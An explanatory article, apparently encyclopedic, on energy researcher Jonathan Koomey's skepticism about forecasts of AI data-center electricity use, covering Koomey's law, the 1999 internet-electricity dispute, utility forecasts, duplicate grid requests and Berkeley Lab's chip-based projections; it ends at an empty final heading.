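# Jonathan Koomey on forecasts of AI data-center electricity use

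## Koomey's background and the earlier forecasts he disputed

Jonathan Koomey is an American energy researcher who studies how much electricity computers use. A growing share of that use is in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of networked computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. As companies have built more data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), utilities, banks and government agencies have forecast steep growth in electricity demand, and power companies plan new plants and lines around those forecasts. Koomey thinks such forecasts tend to be too high, and that nobody can predict this demand more than a few years ahead. He accepts that demand is growing, and he helped write a 2024 report to Congress that projected substantial growth. His doubts go back to the late 1990s, when two writers claimed that the internet would soon use half of America's electricity.

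Koomey was then a staff scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center in California, where he had worked on the electricity use of computers since the early 1990s. He went on leave in August 2003, according to the lab's *Information Technology and Resource Use*, and did not return to his old post. By the time he gave the talk *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (Koomey, 2010), he was a consulting professor at Stanford University. He now runs his own firm, Koomey Analytics. Companies with a stake in the subject pay for some of his work. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, funded Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, whose acknowledgments list AMD, Amazon and Microsoft as funders of his other projects. It isn't obvious that these companies gain from low forecasts, since Nvidia's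 sales depend on fast growth.

### Koomey's law and the arithmetic of electricity use

Koomey is best known for Koomey's law, which describes a trend in the energy efficiency of computing. In 2011, he and three co-authors reported that the number of computations a machine performs per kilowatt-hour of electricity had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, when computers ran on vacuum tubes. Koomey told MIT Technology Review, for *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011), that the trend was older than the transistor and did not depend on any one component. Making parts smaller and shortening the time signals take to travel between them makes a machine faster and also reduces the energy each computation needs.

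Over five decades this compounds to a factor of more than ten billion, according to Koomey's 2016 article in Electronic Design. The article also reports that the pace later slowed. When Koomey revisited the 2011 data for *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, he found that the doubling time had stretched to about 2.6 years after 2000, because the shrinking of transistors had run into physical limits. At that rate, efficiency grows about 14-fold in a decade, compared with about 76-fold when it doubles every 1.6 years.

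Koomey's law describes computers' efficiency at peak output. Most computers spend much of their time idle or nearly idle while still drawing power, and their efficiency in ordinary use can improve faster or slower than their peak efficiency.

The debate involves measures of both power and energy. Power is the rate at which a machine draws electricity, usually measured for large facilities in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Energy is power added up over time, measured here in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours. A facility that draws one gigawatt around the clock for a year uses 8.76 TWh. Few loads are that steady, so the two measures can give different impressions of the same demand. In *Sorry, Wrong Number*, Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002) write that a megawatt (a thousandth of a gigawatt) of generating capacity could serve about 1,200 Californian homes on average,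 but only about 600 at the hour of highest demand.

Koomey reasons about all of this with one identity, which he set out again in the slides for an August 2026 talk, *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*:

*electricity per year = computations per year ÷ computations per kilowatt-hour*

Koomey calls the numerator service demand, the amount of computing people want done. The denominator is computing efficiency, averaged over all the machines in use and all the hours they run, so it is broader than the efficiency in Koomey's law. The identity is true by definition and predicts nothing, but it is useful for checking forecasts. Anyone who projects electricity use has assumed something about both terms, often without stating it, and Koomey complains that people tend to underestimate efficiency.

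### The dispute over the internet's electricity, 1999 to 2002

On 31 May 1999, *Forbes* magazine published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber, a columnist, and Mark Mills, a consultant. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the quarrel that followed. Huber and Mills accepted that chips were becoming more efficient but argued that demand for computing was growing much faster. They estimated that the internet used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of US electricity, and that all computers used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the digital economy within a decade.

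The figures came from a longer report that Mills had written for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal suppliers' association. Mills had multiplied the number of devices by the power each drew and the hours it ran. Koomey's group used the same kind of bottom-up model, so it could compare its inputs with his line by line. It did so in a December 1999 memo, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"*. Mills's total was 295 TWh, while the group's was 36 TWh.

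| Item | Mills (TWh) | Berkeley Lab (TWh) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each with cooling, instead of 250 kW |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Mills had counted websites as servers |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Recalculated from minutes of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 W each, instead of 1,000 W |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 200 W, and fewer hours online |
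| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 300 W, instead of 1,000 W |
| Local network routers | 8 | 0.4 | 50 W, instead of 1,000 W |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | At most 300 kWh per PC |

Mainframes were the largest item. Mills had assumed that each machine drew 125 kW and needed another 125 kW for cooling. Berkeley Lab's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world, drew 150 kW with some 600 processors, while a typical new IBM mainframe drew perhaps 3 kW. The group quadrupled the IBM figure to allow for disks and tapes, added half for cooling, and still got less than a tenth of Mills's number. Part of the general problem was that the rating printed on electronic equipment gives the most its power supply could draw, while actual use is typically a third to a half of that.

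Some of the group's corrections were guesses too. They had no data on how many websites shared a server, so they assumed five. They assumed seven hours a week of home use, midway between surveys that found two and twelve. But doubling all their figures would still give only 72 TWh, about a quarter of Mills's total.

Kawamoto, Koomey and colleagues (2001) made a fuller count in *Electricity Used by Office Equipment and Network Equipment in the U.S.* They worked out how many machines of each type were in use from shipments and lifetimes, then estimated how long each spent active, in low-power mode or off. Their total for 1999 was 74 TWh, about 2% of US electricity, or 3% with telecommunications and electronics manufacturing included. Servers were a weak point because measurements ranged from 50 to 270 watts, and the group used an average of 75. The lab's 1995 forecast for 1999, made before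 the internet mattered much, was within 15% of the new estimate. Analysts at the consultancy Arthur D. Little, working for the Department of Energy, later reached similar results.

Mills defended his approach before a congressional subcommittee in February 2000. He called it a ballpark method, like estimating a stadium crowd from the stock of hot dogs and soft drinks, and pointed out that Americans had installed over a trillion dollars' worth of computer hardware in three years. Koomey (2000) answered in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* that a ballpark estimate is only as good as its assumptions, and that spending is a poor guide to electricity use. For example, buyers were spending more on mainframes than ten years earlier, but the power each one used had fallen by more than half. He also noted that US electricity sales had grown 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and 2.1%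 a year since, although internet use had grown rapidly and the economy was growing faster. Koomey conceded that it would take several more years of such data to settle the matter, and based his argument on the device counts.

The forecast that computers would use half of US electricity was weaker than the estimates for 1999. Koomey, Calwell and colleagues tested it by assigning computers half of the government's projection of total US electricity use in 2010. Computers' electricity use would have to grow by a factor of four and a half in eleven years. Electricity use for everything else, from refrigerators to steel mills, would have to fall by a third, despite 12% more households and 32% more industrial output. Even with the faster total growth that Mills expected, other uses would have to shrink by more than 15%. Mills had published no account of what equipment people would buy or how much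 power it would draw. In a 2026 presentation, NASEO, the association of US state energy officials, compared the forecast with the outcome and reported that data centers used about 2% of US electricity in 2010. That figure excludes desktop computers, but no plausible allowance for them would bring the total close to half.

The numbers spread anyway. Koomey and colleagues found six news stories, three editorials and five investment-bank reports that repeated them with little or no hint of a dispute. Bryce reported in the trade magazine *Interactive Week* that George W. Bush used the 8% figure in a presidential campaign speech in Michigan in September 2000. Much of the damage came from publications losing track of where the figures originated. *USA Today* credited the 13% to the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body. Two other publications credited versions of the numbers to the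 Energy Information Administration, whose head had told Congress that Mills's estimates were much too high. The Associated Press gave a range of 1% to 13% for the internet, combining Berkeley Lab's internet figure with Mills's figure for all computers. Mills had reached the 13% by adding 5 percentage points to his internet figure, based on his misreading of a 1996 article by Koomey.

The timing helped the forecast gain acceptance, because the internet boom was at its height and California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001 seemed to need an explanation. Some readers also had money at stake. Banks recommended energy-technology stocks on the strength of the forecast, and one large maker of generators considered changing its strategy until someone showed it the measured data. In a 2025 interview with Latitude Media, Koomey said the episode had left him skeptical of such projections, because there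 are always people who have an interest in promoting a story of fast growth.

### What happened after 2000

Between 2000 and 2005, the electricity that data centers used roughly doubled, both in the United States and worldwide, though from a much smaller base than Huber and Mills had supposed. Service demand grew faster than efficiency during those five years, as they had predicted. Growth then slowed. Worldwide use rose by about 56% from 2005 to 2010, according to figures from Koomey that MIT Technology Review reported. Koomey credits the industry, which worked on efficiency after seeing its consumption climb, but the 2009 recession also contributed by reducing server purchases.

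Koomey most often cites the years from 2010 to 2018. His source is *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020), a *Science* paper he wrote with four others, which put data centers at about 1% of the world's electricity use. According to Energy Central's *Data Center Demand*, the services that data centers delivered grew to 6.5 times their 2010 level over the period, while their electricity use grew by 6.5%. Efficiency therefore rose about sixfold.

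Services grew by about 26% a year and efficiency by about 25%, so electricity use grew by less than 1% a year. Had efficiency improved by 20% a year instead, electricity use would have risen by about half over the period. A forecaster in 2010 would have needed to get both rates almost exactly right. This supports Koomey's doubts about forecasting more than it supports expecting consumption to stay flat.

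Several changes produced the gain. Chips improved, though more slowly than before 2000. Operators adopted virtualization, software that lets one physical server do the work of several, so fewer machines sat idle. Companies also moved computing from small in-house server rooms to hyperscale data centers, the very large facilities run by firms such as Google and Amazon, which keep machines busier and use much less electricity for cooling. These changes slowed the growth in server purchases. Berkeley Lab found that US server shipments grew 15% a year from 2000 to 2005, 5% a year from 2005 to 2010 and 3% a year after that, and nearly all of the growth after 2010 was in servers for hyperscale facilities.

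The efficiency gains from moving to hyperscale data centers cannot be repeated. Shayle Kann, who interviewed Koomey for Latitude Media, pointed out to him that these large data centers already exist and that AI companies are building in them from the start. Virtualization has a similar limit, because a server that is already busy has little idle time left to fill. Better chips and software can still add to efficiency, but without the one-time gains that helped hold consumption level in the 2010s. Eric Masanet, the lead author of the *Science* paper, told Tasoff at the time, for *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date*, that the remaining potential would last "several more years", and warned of a possible sharp rise in energy use later in the decade.

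## Koomey's case against current AI electricity forecasts

Koomey's first publications on the AI boom called for standard scenarios and did not dispute anyone's forecast. In April 2024, he and six co-authors published a commentary in *Nature* that asked for a set covering AI's effect on greenhouse gas emissions, with each scenario describing a possible future but not necessarily the likely one. Koomey (2024) wrote in *Our Nature commentary on AI scenarios, out today* that policymakers and investors needed such a set to make sound decisions. *Will AI help or harm the planet?* (2024), published by the Exponential Roadmap Initiative, which another co-author helped found, reported the group's view that AI's direct emissions were still small but its energy use could "skyrocket".

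Later that year, Koomey, Masanet and Nuoa Lei wrote an article for the journal *Joule* about the data that bottom-up models of AI data centers lacked. They cited cryptocurrency mining, in which computers use electricity to compete for digital coins, as a warning. Mining's electricity use grew moderately for years and then rose rapidly, while analysts struggled to measure and explain the change. The three wrote that AI data centers had much more potential for growth than mining, in a passage that Koomey (2024) reproduced in *Our new article in Joule*.

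He turned to the forecasts themselves in the February 2025 report with Schmidt and Das, published by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Since then he has addressed the people who approve and pay for utilities' plans. In March 2026, he and four co-authors issued a guide for regulators with GridLab, a group that advises on electricity policy. *New report out today* (Koomey, 2026) lists a warning about inflated or duplicate requests for grid connections among the guide's main points. In August 2026, he told the Ohio Manufacturers' Association that AI's electricity use would show "impressive growth" in the near term, but that planners should also consider scenarios in which it later declines.

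### What the 2025 study found

Many US utilities and grid operators report their load forecasts and electricity generation to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission each year on Form 714. Koomey and colleagues compiled these filings for 14 utilities and grid operators that accounted for about three quarters of US generation in 2023. Generation rose slowly from 2009 to 2023, and the forecasts were typically too high. The 2023 forecasts showed much faster growth than earlier ones, together implying an increase of about 26% by 2033, or 2.4% a year. PJM, the grid operator for a large region that includes Virginia, expected about 30%. Georgia Power expected about 75%, or nearly 6% a year.

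Koomey and his co-authors found no evidence of explosive growth in national electricity use, although some states and utilities were seeing substantial growth. National use had grown about 0.3% a year since 2014 and had fallen slightly in 2023. Correcting for weather and for rooftop solar power, which official sales figures miss, made little difference.

Flat national electricity use was good evidence against a national power shortage in 2023, but it was a poor measure of how fast data centers were growing. Berkeley Lab estimates that data centers' share of US electricity use rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023. Even that doubling added less than 1% a year to the national total, an increase that mild weather or efficiency gains elsewhere could hide. Koomey told Latitude Media that the increase was not visible in the national figures and that analysts still had to explain why.

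In the same interview, Koomey estimated how much growth he would consider reasonable. If data centers went from 5% to 10% of US electricity in five years, they would add about 1% a year to national demand. Electric vehicles, heating and industry might add another 1% or 2%. He thought the total, perhaps 3% a year, was manageable. The 14 utilities and grid operators together forecast less than that, 2.4% a year. National use then grew 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, according to Koomey's Ohio slides. His study therefore gives little reason to think the combined forecast was too high. His objections are stronger against steep local forecasts, such as Georgia Power's, and against the word "explosive".

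In the study, Koomey's group also compared data centers with other sources of new demand. They started from a scenario in the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a US government report, in which vehicles, heating and industry switch rapidly to electricity between 2020 and 2030. They then added the highest data-center projection that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had published in May 2024. In the combined scenario, data centers used about 8% of US electricity in 2030, up from 2% in 2020, and accounted for 25% of the decade's growth in electricity use. The group called this a bounding case because EPRI's projection was at the high end of recent forecasts.

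The 25% is less of an upper limit than it looks, because the scenario also assumes high growth in other electricity uses, which reduces data centers' share of the growth. The three percentages imply that total US electricity use would grow by about 35% in the decade. If other uses grew half as much as the scenario assumed, the same data centers would account for about 40% of the growth.

The projection for data centers also went out of date quickly. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, EPRI's update (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), puts data centers at 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Berkeley Lab's update (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), puts them at 9.5% to 15.3%. EPRI calculates that its old high case came to slightly more than 9%, so the new ranges start at about the old high end. Koomey would say that these new projections still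 prove nothing about 2030.

Nvidia, which paid for the 2025 study, profits from fast growth but also has a reason to welcome lower forecasts. Fear of power shortages and higher bills can turn regulators and local residents against the data centers that use its chips, and a finding that there is no national emergency helps calm that fear. But the study takes its main figures from public Form 714 filings, which anyone can check, and Koomey has criticized forecasters for trusting Nvidia's sales plans. The funding is a much stronger reason to scrutinize the study's framing, such as the scenario that makes data centers look small beside everything else, than to doubt those figures.

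### Reasons forecasts may run high

Koomey's best-known explanation for inflated forecasts is double counting. Developers compare sites in several states and ask several utilities about electricity rates and incentives before choosing a site. He told St. John, in *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That's a big problem*, that a developer may approach five or more utilities about a single data center, and that if each one plans for it, they will build far too much. Developers keep these inquiries secret, and nobody publishes a national or regional list that would expose the duplicates.

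Others have found the same thing. Fortune (2025) reported that PJM and Texas lawmakers discovered developers were submitting requests in several utilities' territories, often without telling the utilities about the other requests. London Economics International (2025), a consultancy, found an inherent bias in data-center forecasts and traced it partly to the way developers do business.

How much duplicate requests inflate a forecast depends on how utilities count them. Suppose a developer plans one 500-megawatt data center and approaches five utilities. If all five count it in full, they plan for 2,500 megawatts between them. If each counts it at a 20% probability, the total is the correct 500 megawatts, but one utility is 400 megawatts short and the other four each have 100 megawatts too much. Koomey's group reported in 2025 that utilities were starting to assign such probabilities and to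 tighten their rules on which projects to count. That should help with the national total more than with any one utility's plans.

In Ohio, Koomey quoted James Burke, the chief executive of Vistra, a large owner of power plants. Burke thought the queues of interconnection requests might be "overstated anywhere from three to five times what might actually materialize". The remark is striking because his company profits when demand is high. But it doesn't follow that forecasts are three to five times too high, because many forecasters already discount the queues heavily. Double-counted requests also can't affect a forecast that starts from chip shipments, as Berkeley Lab's does.

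Utilities have a financial incentive to forecast high demand. In most of the United States they earn a guaranteed profit on what they spend on power plants and lines, so they benefit from forecasts that justify more construction. In *If you think new electricity load growth is a crisis, think again*, Koomey accused utilities of fanning a crisis mentality out of self-interest, with data that were incomplete at best. Some of their customers have complained too. In 2024, Microsoft objected that Georgia Power was counting projects whose developers had not yet chosen a location, and that this could lead the utility to buy too much fossil-fuel generation.

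Koomey's Ohio slides also give a more sympathetic reason for high forecasts. If a utility builds too little, its customers may face blackouts, which are more dangerous than the higher bills they pay if it builds too much. A careful planner therefore prepares for more demand than she expects. This is a sensible way to run a grid, but the planning figure is misleading when someone quotes it as a best estimate.

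Technology companies want to be sure of having power if they decide to build. Where requesting power costs little, they have reason to ask for more than they are likely to need. Speculators who hold land near power lines also submit requests, sometimes without a customer.

Koomey told Latitude Media that forecasters outside the utilities usually treat Nvidia's projection of how many AI systems it will sell as a forecast of growth. But Nvidia may sell fewer than it plans, and buyers may find ways to get more out of each one. Koomey also suspects consulting firms of inflating their forecasts, because bold numbers attract attention and clients.

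Koomey's complaint about Nvidia's plans needs qualifying, because the 2024 Berkeley Lab report he helped write also relied on AI chip shipments and orders. He says the difference is that readers can reproduce the lab's calculation and see its assumptions. That makes its errors easier to find, but it does not make chip orders a better guide to electricity use in 2030.

All these incentives are real, but they show only which way forecasts are likely to err, not by how much. Koomey's best measurement is the Form 714 record from 2009 to 2023, when forecasts typically exceeded generation. Data centers were a small part of US demand for most of that time, so duplicate requests and Nvidia's sales plans probably had little to do with those errors. Forecasters kept expecting growth when there was hardly any, and the same habit might produce errors in either direction once demand starts to grow.

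### Uncertain baselines and unusual growth rates

Koomey also doubts the figures that forecasts start from. In January 2024, the International Energy Agency estimated how much electricity the world's data centers had used in 2022. In October, it gave a range of 240 to 340 TWh for the same year, with the January estimate at the top. Koomey and colleagues could not tell from either publication how the agency had calculated its figures. Forecasts extrapolated from them would differ widely because, compared with a peer-reviewed estimate for 2020, the top of the range implies growth of more than 20% a year and the bottom about 3%.

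The uncertainty persists because companies keep much of the data secret, and the market-research firms that collect some of it release it late. Koomey says trustworthy figures arrive two or three years after the period they cover. By then, a fast-growing industry may have changed considerably.

Still, this disagreement is much smaller than the one in 1999, when Mills's figure was eight times Berkeley Lab's. Koomey himself has also come to rely on the IEA. In February 2026, he and Masanet cited its estimate in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that data centers used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, up from about 1% in 2020. The 2025 study had left open whether the growth after 2020 was real.

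Koomey's group judged the projections by comparing them with the fastest growth on record, 16% a year from 2000 to 2005. The table gives the worldwide figures, including projections from the bank Goldman Sachs and the research firm Brownridge. The last column shows the total growth at each rate over the whole period.

| Worldwide data-center electricity | Period | Growth per year | Multiple over the period |
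|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 2000–2005 | 16% | 2.1 |
| Historical | 2005–2010 | 9% | 1.5 |
| IEA projection | 2022–2026 | 18% | 1.9 |
| Goldman Sachs projection | 2023–2030 | Just under 15% | 2.6 |
| Brownridge projection | 2023–2030 | 28% | 5.6 |

Koomey and his co-authors thought growth of 16% a year or more was unlikely to last long, because the industry is much bigger than it was in 2000. The same percentage growth now requires far more buildings, chips and power plants. By this standard, Brownridge's projection looks doubtful, and the IEA's is questionable mainly if someone extends it past 2026. Goldman Sachs's rate is slightly below the historical one, but the bank expected it to last seven years instead of five. Several of the US projections the group examined, including those from the consultancy McKinsey, were closer to the slower growth of 2005 to 2010.

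One earlier boom is weak evidence of a limit on how fast electricity use can grow, and the group called such comparisons suggestive but not conclusive. The average growth rate can also hide a part that is growing much faster. According to the IEA, servers with AI accelerators used about 15% of data-center electricity in 2024. If that part grew 50% a year and the rest grew 5%, the total would more than double in five years, growing about 17% a year. The main question is whether AI can keep up such a pace, and the record from 2000 to 2005 is little help in answering it.

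### Bias, guesswork and the high end of the range

Koomey claims that long-range forecasts are biased upward, that they are guesswork beyond a few years, and that the conventional view lies at the high end of the plausible range. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

Comparing past forecasts with what happened shows whether they were biased high or low. The Form 714 filings support Koomey's claim of bias for utilities before 2023, and the 1999 forecasts of internet electricity use are an extreme example from outside the industry.

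Koomey told Latitude Media that analysts have some idea of the next two or three years, because they can see what companies are planning to build. In the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *What If Tech Execs Don’t Really Need All These Data Centers?*, he said that nobody knows how much electricity AI data centers will use in "three to four years". Koomey and Masanet list what a longer forecast would have to get right: how much computing people want, how efficient it becomes, how much energy cooling takes, how fast companies can build, and what governments do. They describe the result as deep uncertainty, meaning that analysts cannot assign defensible probabilities to the outcomes. They therefore advise caution about projections of modest growth as well as high ones.

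In Ohio, Koomey went further, saying the conventional view was "likely to be at the high end of the scenario range, in my judgement". He gave many reasons. AI companies have been charging less than their services cost, but that is changing. Users are growing more resistant, local subsidies are disappearing, and states are adding restrictions. Generating equipment takes a long time to arrive, and investors may not earn enough to keep paying for construction. He also expects smaller models and more efficient computing to reduce the electricity AI needs. But he also listed AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and are increasing the demand for computing. And a shortage of generators may only delay demand, so that a data center planned for 2030 opens in 2032.

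Read strictly, these two views conflict, because if nobody can assign probabilities to outcomes several years away, nobody can say that demand will probably be lower than the conventional forecast. They are compatible if Koomey means only that the forecast is near the top of the possible range, which he can say without assigning probabilities. Factories can make only so many chips and turbines by a given year. If a forecast assumes that companies will build as fast as those limits allow, many things could make demand fall short of it, including a collapse in investment, and few could push demand above it.

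This reading works only if one knows roughly where the limits are. Koomey's group called the top of EPRI's 2024 range for 2030 "extremely high", but other forecasters exceeded it within about a year, and EPRI's own range for 2030 was 60% higher in its 2026 report.

Koomey has also made a forecast. When Latitude Media's interviewer pressed him in early 2025, he reluctantly said that another doubling of data-center electricity use would not surprise him, but "probably that's about it". Since data centers start from about 5% of US electricity use, their share would level off near 10%, close to the bottom of the range that Berkeley Lab now gives for 2030. He may turn out to be right, but by his own account of what anyone can know, his forecast deserves no more confidence than the ones he criticizes.

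A utility should build less if the conventional forecast is too high, but if long-range forecasts are guesswork, it should prepare for a wide range of demand and make sure that other customers don't pay for its mistakes. Koomey recommends contracts under which data-center companies pay for an agreed minimum of electricity whether or not they use it. Under a settlement that the utility AEP Ohio and state regulators proposed in October 2024, for example, data centers would commit for 12 years to pay for at least 85% of the energy they said they needed. Such contracts protect other customers without requiring anyone to predict demand in 2035, and Koomey's evidence supports them much better than it supports building less.

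## The case for steep growth and how the forecasts have fared

The best case for steep growth comes from counting chips, a method that doesn't rely on the inflated requests Koomey objects to. Researchers at Berkeley Lab use it to forecast data centers' electricity use for the Department of Energy. Koomey co-authored their December 2024 report, which projected that use would rise from 176 TWh in 2023 to between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. Smith and colleagues wrote the June 2026 update without him. They project 649 TWh for 2030, which would be 11.8% of US electricity and more than three times the 192 TWh they estimate for 2024.

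### How Berkeley Lab's model works

The researchers start by buying data from market-research firms on how many servers and accelerators (chips specialized for AI work, such as GPUs) manufacturers have shipped and will probably ship. The latest data show US data centers receiving 19 million accelerators in 2030, up from about 7 million in 2024.

They then work out how many servers are running by adding each year's shipments to the stock and subtracting retired servers. They assume AI servers with accelerators last five years. On this basis, the number of AI servers grows from about 4 million in 2024 to nearly 19 million in 2030.

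The next step is to estimate how much power each server draws on average:

*average power = (power when busy × share of time busy) + (power when idle × share of time idle)*

An idle AI server still draws about 20% of its maximum power, according to measurements in a study that Koomey co-wrote. The lab assumes that servers training AI models are busy 80% of the time. It assumes that servers answering users' requests will be busy only 20% of the time in 2030, because companies install enough of them for the busiest hours. The 2024 report had assumed 40%, but the researchers lowered it after industry experts told them it was too high.

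Finally, they multiply by the 8,760 hours in a year, add storage and networking equipment, and allow for cooling and power losses. In 2030, each kilowatt-hour used by the computing equipment would need another 0.36 kWh for cooling and power losses. The percentages in the update imply that AI servers, drawing a little over 2 kW each, would use about 357 TWh. Conventional servers would use 68 TWh, storage and networking 52 TWh, and cooling and power losses 172 TWh.

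The researchers also varied their assumptions. With 15% fewer accelerators, the total for 2030 falls to 578 TWh. If AI servers last four years instead of five, it falls to 590 TWh. The least certain assumption, how heavily the servers are used, changes the total most. If servers answering requests are busy 30% of the time and idle AI servers draw 30% of maximum power, the total rises to 782 TWh. It ranges from 521 TWh with all the low assumptions combined to 843 TWh with all the high ones.

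Over a year, 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW. Data centers need larger grid connections than that because they keep spare capacity for backup and maintenance. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use half of their connection capacity on average, so the country would need 148 GW of capacity in 2030. Many industry forecasts give capacity in gigawatts, and a reader who mistakes it for average use will overstate electricity consumption by a factor of about two.

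The model doesn't estimate how much computing people want, so it avoids one of the hardest parts of Koomey's equation. It also doesn't assume that more efficient chips will reduce electricity use. If next year's chips do twice as much computing per kilowatt-hour, the model's total for electricity use stays the same unless companies buy fewer chips or run them less.

Recent experience supports this treatment. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. The main AI providers reported three times as many users as a year earlier, and newer uses such as video generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer.

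The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes some of the extra use to efficiency gains, which make AI cheaper and so more widely used. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving. It's hard to tell how much of the growth would have happened anyway. Efficiency gains have not kept AI's electricity use flat the way they did for data centers in the 2010s, and there is less left to gain from better buildings, because cooling and power losses in facilities that serve AI equipment already add only about 14% to the equipment's own use.

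### How forecasters have revised their projections

Several forecasters have raised their projections sharply. EPRI's range for 2030 is 60% higher than before. The research firm BloombergNEF now expects 118 GW of US data-center capacity in 2030 (*Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook*, 2026). S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives 183 GW, including cryptocurrency mines.

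| Forecast | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF: US capacity, 2030 | 78 GW (December 2025) | 118 GW (July 2026) | Up 52% |
| BloombergNEF: US capacity, 2035 | 106 GW (December 2025) | 194 GW (July 2026) | Up 83% |
| S&P Global: US grid power demand, 2030 | 117 GW (June 2025) | 183 GW (April 2026) | Up 56% |
| Smith and colleagues: US electricity use, 2028 | 325–580 TWh (December 2024) | 464 TWh (June 2026) | Near the middle of the old range |
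| IEA: world electricity use, 2030 | About the same (April 2025) | 950 TWh (April 2026) | Almost none |

The Berkeley Lab and IEA forecasts, which both start from equipment shipments, hardly changed. BloombergNEF's rose mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects since December. Wilson and colleagues also used announced plans in EPRI's scenarios. Koomey's warnings about announced projects apply to these increases, so the increases are weaker evidence for fast growth than their size suggests.

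But counting chips can also give a higher answer. BloombergNEF calculated that expected sales of AI chips would require 42 GW more US data-center capacity in 2030 than its main forecast, Utility Dive (2026) reported. The firm treats this as an upper bound, because companies may not be able to build and power data centers fast enough to use all the chips.

Forecasts based on chips can also differ widely from each other. In 2025, the IEA projected 425 TWh for the United States in 2030, according to Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption*. Berkeley Lab's figure is about 50% higher. Smith and colleagues describe the two methods as broadly consistent and attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments. If both Berkeley Lab's US figure and the IEA's current world figure were right, the United States would account for 68% of the world's data-center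 electricity use in 2030, up from roughly half in 2025.

### Comparing the forecasts with what happened

The estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, favors Koomey because it is at the low end of the range that the 2024 report gave for that year. Smith and colleagues also lowered the figure for 2023 from 176 to about 168 TWh. Newer data showed that manufacturers had shipped fewer GPUs than the lab had thought, and the servers answering users' requests were probably less busy than it had thought. Nobody meters all US data centers, though, so this compares two versions of a model rather than a forecast with a measurement.

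In 2025, growth was faster than some forecasters expected. S&P predicted in June that data centers would need 58 GW of grid power by the end of the year, but they needed 64.4 GW, 11% more. BloombergNEF counted more than 47 GW of installed capacity, 16% above its forecast. The IEA correctly projected that data centers' worldwide electricity use would grow 17%. Koomey thinks analysts have some idea of what will happen over the next two or three years, but S&P's forecast was too low over just six months.

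National electricity use has also roughly kept pace with the combined utility forecast that Koomey questioned, growing 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. The comparison is loose because the forecast left out about a quarter of US generation and ran to 2033.

The growth figure for 2025 depends on the source. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) put US electricity use at 4,110 TWh for 2024 in Reuters' *US power use to reach record highs in 2025 and 2026* (2025), and at 4,195 TWh for 2025 in Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). That is growth of 2.1%, although the agency may have revised the 2024 figure in between. Generation rose 2.8%, according to the EIA's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again*.

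Data centers probably accounted for nearly half of the increase in national electricity use in 2025. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers' consumption grew 22% that year, or about 42 TWh, while the national total rose by 85 to 100 TWh. When Koomey spoke to Latitude Media in early 2025, he could not see data centers' growth in the national figures, but it was large enough to see by the end of the year.

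### How many requested projects developers build

The evidence on grid requests supports Koomey much more clearly. *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, by RMI, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, covers Texas and Ohio. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, found that large customers due to connect between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and that the data centers among them reached only about half the load they had requested. ERCOT now assumes that new projects will also be late and use half of what they request.

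Data-center developers had asked the utility AEP Ohio for 30 GW, nearly three times its typical peak demand. In 2025, Ohio regulators approved a tariff that required developers to show they could pay, cover the cost of grid studies and accept a fee for backing out. Developers then signed contracts for 5.6 GW, less than a fifth of what they had requested.

Most of the requests in Ohio were therefore not firm plans, but the remaining growth is very large. AEP Ohio already had contracts for 12.2 GW before the new ones, so it now expects 17.8 GW of data centers by 2035. Its typical peak demand from all customers is 10.5 GW. If the data centers used only half of their contracted power, as the ones in Texas did, they would still nearly double its load.

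The Texas result is also compatible with Berkeley Lab's projection, which already assumes that data centers use half of their connection capacity. Some Texas facilities may use more later, because operators install servers gradually and often ask for a larger connection than they need at first. The result supports discounting connection requests but gives little reason to discount a forecast based on chips.

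Other evidence suggests that many announced projects will be late or never open. RMI cites a May 2026 JP Morgan analysis, which found that more than 60% of the capacity developers had planned to complete in 2027 was not yet under construction. BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest US projects came from companies that had never built a data center. In Texas, requests from large customers reached more than 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA, while the state's record peak demand is 85 GW.

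### Why estimates for 2025 disagree

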